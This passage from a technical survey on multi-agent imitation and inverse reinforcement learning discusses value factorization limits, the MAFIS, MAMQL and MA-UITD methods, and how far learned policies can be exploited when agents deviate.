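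Non-negative weights also limit how agents' actions can interact within a step. If $Q_1$ ranks A above B for the first agent, $Q_{\text{tot}}$ cannot rank B above A, whatever the second agent does. In the coordination game, however, A is better when the other player chooses A, and B is better when the other chooses B. Even though the players share a reward, no mixing network with non-negative weights can represent these payoffs if the critics and weights depend only on the state. Marginal critics can still be accurate because they only have to represent averages, such as each action's average payoff of 0.5 when both players choose A and B with equal probability.

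This limit affects the inferred rewards more than the policies. Individual critics can produce any independent policies that give every action a positive probability, so a factored method can copy players who choose each action with equal probability in the coordination game. But the team reward it infers can't represent the benefit of matching.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function*, use a simpler factorization in a method called MAFIS. It adds the individual critics together with a value decomposition network. Sums have a convenient property:

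$$\log\sum_a\exp\left(\sum_i Q_i(a_i)\right) = \sum_i\log\sum_{a_i}\exp(Q_i(a_i)).$$

The soft value of the team's critic is thus exactly the sum of the individual soft values, and the team's softmax policy is the product of the individual policies. With a nonlinear mixing network, neither is true in general. A sum is more restrictive, however, because the effect of one agent's action on the team's value can't depend on what the others do. Without a regularizer, the team's objective would split into a separate objective for each agent.

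MAFIS also handles continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, where the soft value is an integral instead of a sum. Training requires only the gradient of the soft value, which equals the average gradient of the critic over actions drawn from the softmax policy. Li and colleagues draw these actions by Langevin dynamics, which starts from some action and repeatedly moves it towards higher values while adding random noise. This avoids training a separate policy against the critic. MAFIS can learn with or without further interaction with the environment. It outperformed its baselines on the StarCraft, Gold Miner and particle tasks and on simulated robots with several controllers.

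### Later tests and a successor

Villin and Dimitrakakis independently tested MAMQL, using it and MA-AIRL as baselines in their work on altruism. The conditions favoured MAMQL in one respect, because the demonstrators in their random games followed a quantal response equilibrium and the baselines were given the true $\lambda$. Both baselines still estimated the agents' self-interested rewards incorrectly.

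This failure occurs because the baselines infer the whole reward that guides an agent, including any concern for others. If a chef dislikes a partner's success, that reward includes a penalty whenever the partner does well. A helper who takes it to be the chef's own preference will try to hinder the partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that building altruistic agents from such estimates can produce adversarial ones. Reusing the inferred rewards is therefore risky, although MAMQL could still have predicted the original behaviour well.

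Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, keep the average over other agents but remove MAMQL's need for a simulator. They want to study animals, for which researchers often have recordings but no accurate simulator. They assume that agent $i$'s reward depends only on the state it arrives in:

$$r_i(s') = \Phi(s')^{\top}w_i.$$

All agents share the features $\Phi$, and the weights $w_i$ describe agent $i$'s preferences. For each of the agent's actions, the method learns the expected discounted sum of future features, averaged over the other agents' recorded behaviour. Multiplying this sum by $w_i$ gives the marginal value of the action, so the method obtains an explicit reward without a separate regression.

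Training combines two losses. The first raises the value of each recorded action relative to randomly drawn alternatives, which avoids the integral over continuous actions. The second makes the predicted feature totals at one step agree with those at the next. These totals include no entropy bonus, so the agents' softmax policies satisfy the plain version of the fixed-point condition if they are all consistent with one another. MAMQL uses soft values instead.

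The comparison with random alternatives measures how much more often an agent takes an action than the random draw does, so it recovers softmax values only if the alternatives are drawn uniformly. If the draw already favours common actions, those actions look less valuable than they are. The error from using a single next state can also return in the features, because the second loss holds the next step's predicted totals fixed but still trains $\Phi(s')$. The features can then lower the loss by cancelling random differences between those totals.

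Zhang and colleagues report that the method outperformed its baselines in simulated games with discrete actions. It inferred different rewards for leaders and followers from recordings of animals foraging together. There are no true rewards to compare these with, and Zhang and colleagues present them as one set compatible with the behaviour, not as the only one.

All of these methods aim to reproduce what the demonstrators did, which may not be enough when a learned policy is used with new agents. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives examples in which policies match the experts' frequencies of states and actions exactly, yet an opponent can gain by deviating. This can happen when the deviation leads to states the experts never visit, because the data don't restrict the learner's behaviour there. The paper also proves that if each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, an agent's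 gain from deviating is bounded by an amount proportional to the number of agents and to the error in copying the experts.

Softmax demonstrators give every action some probability, so unlimited recordings would cover every state that a deviation could reach. A finite dataset may not include the actions they rarely choose. The tests of MAMQL measured how well the learned policies played with each other, which gives little evidence of how they behave in states reached through those actions.
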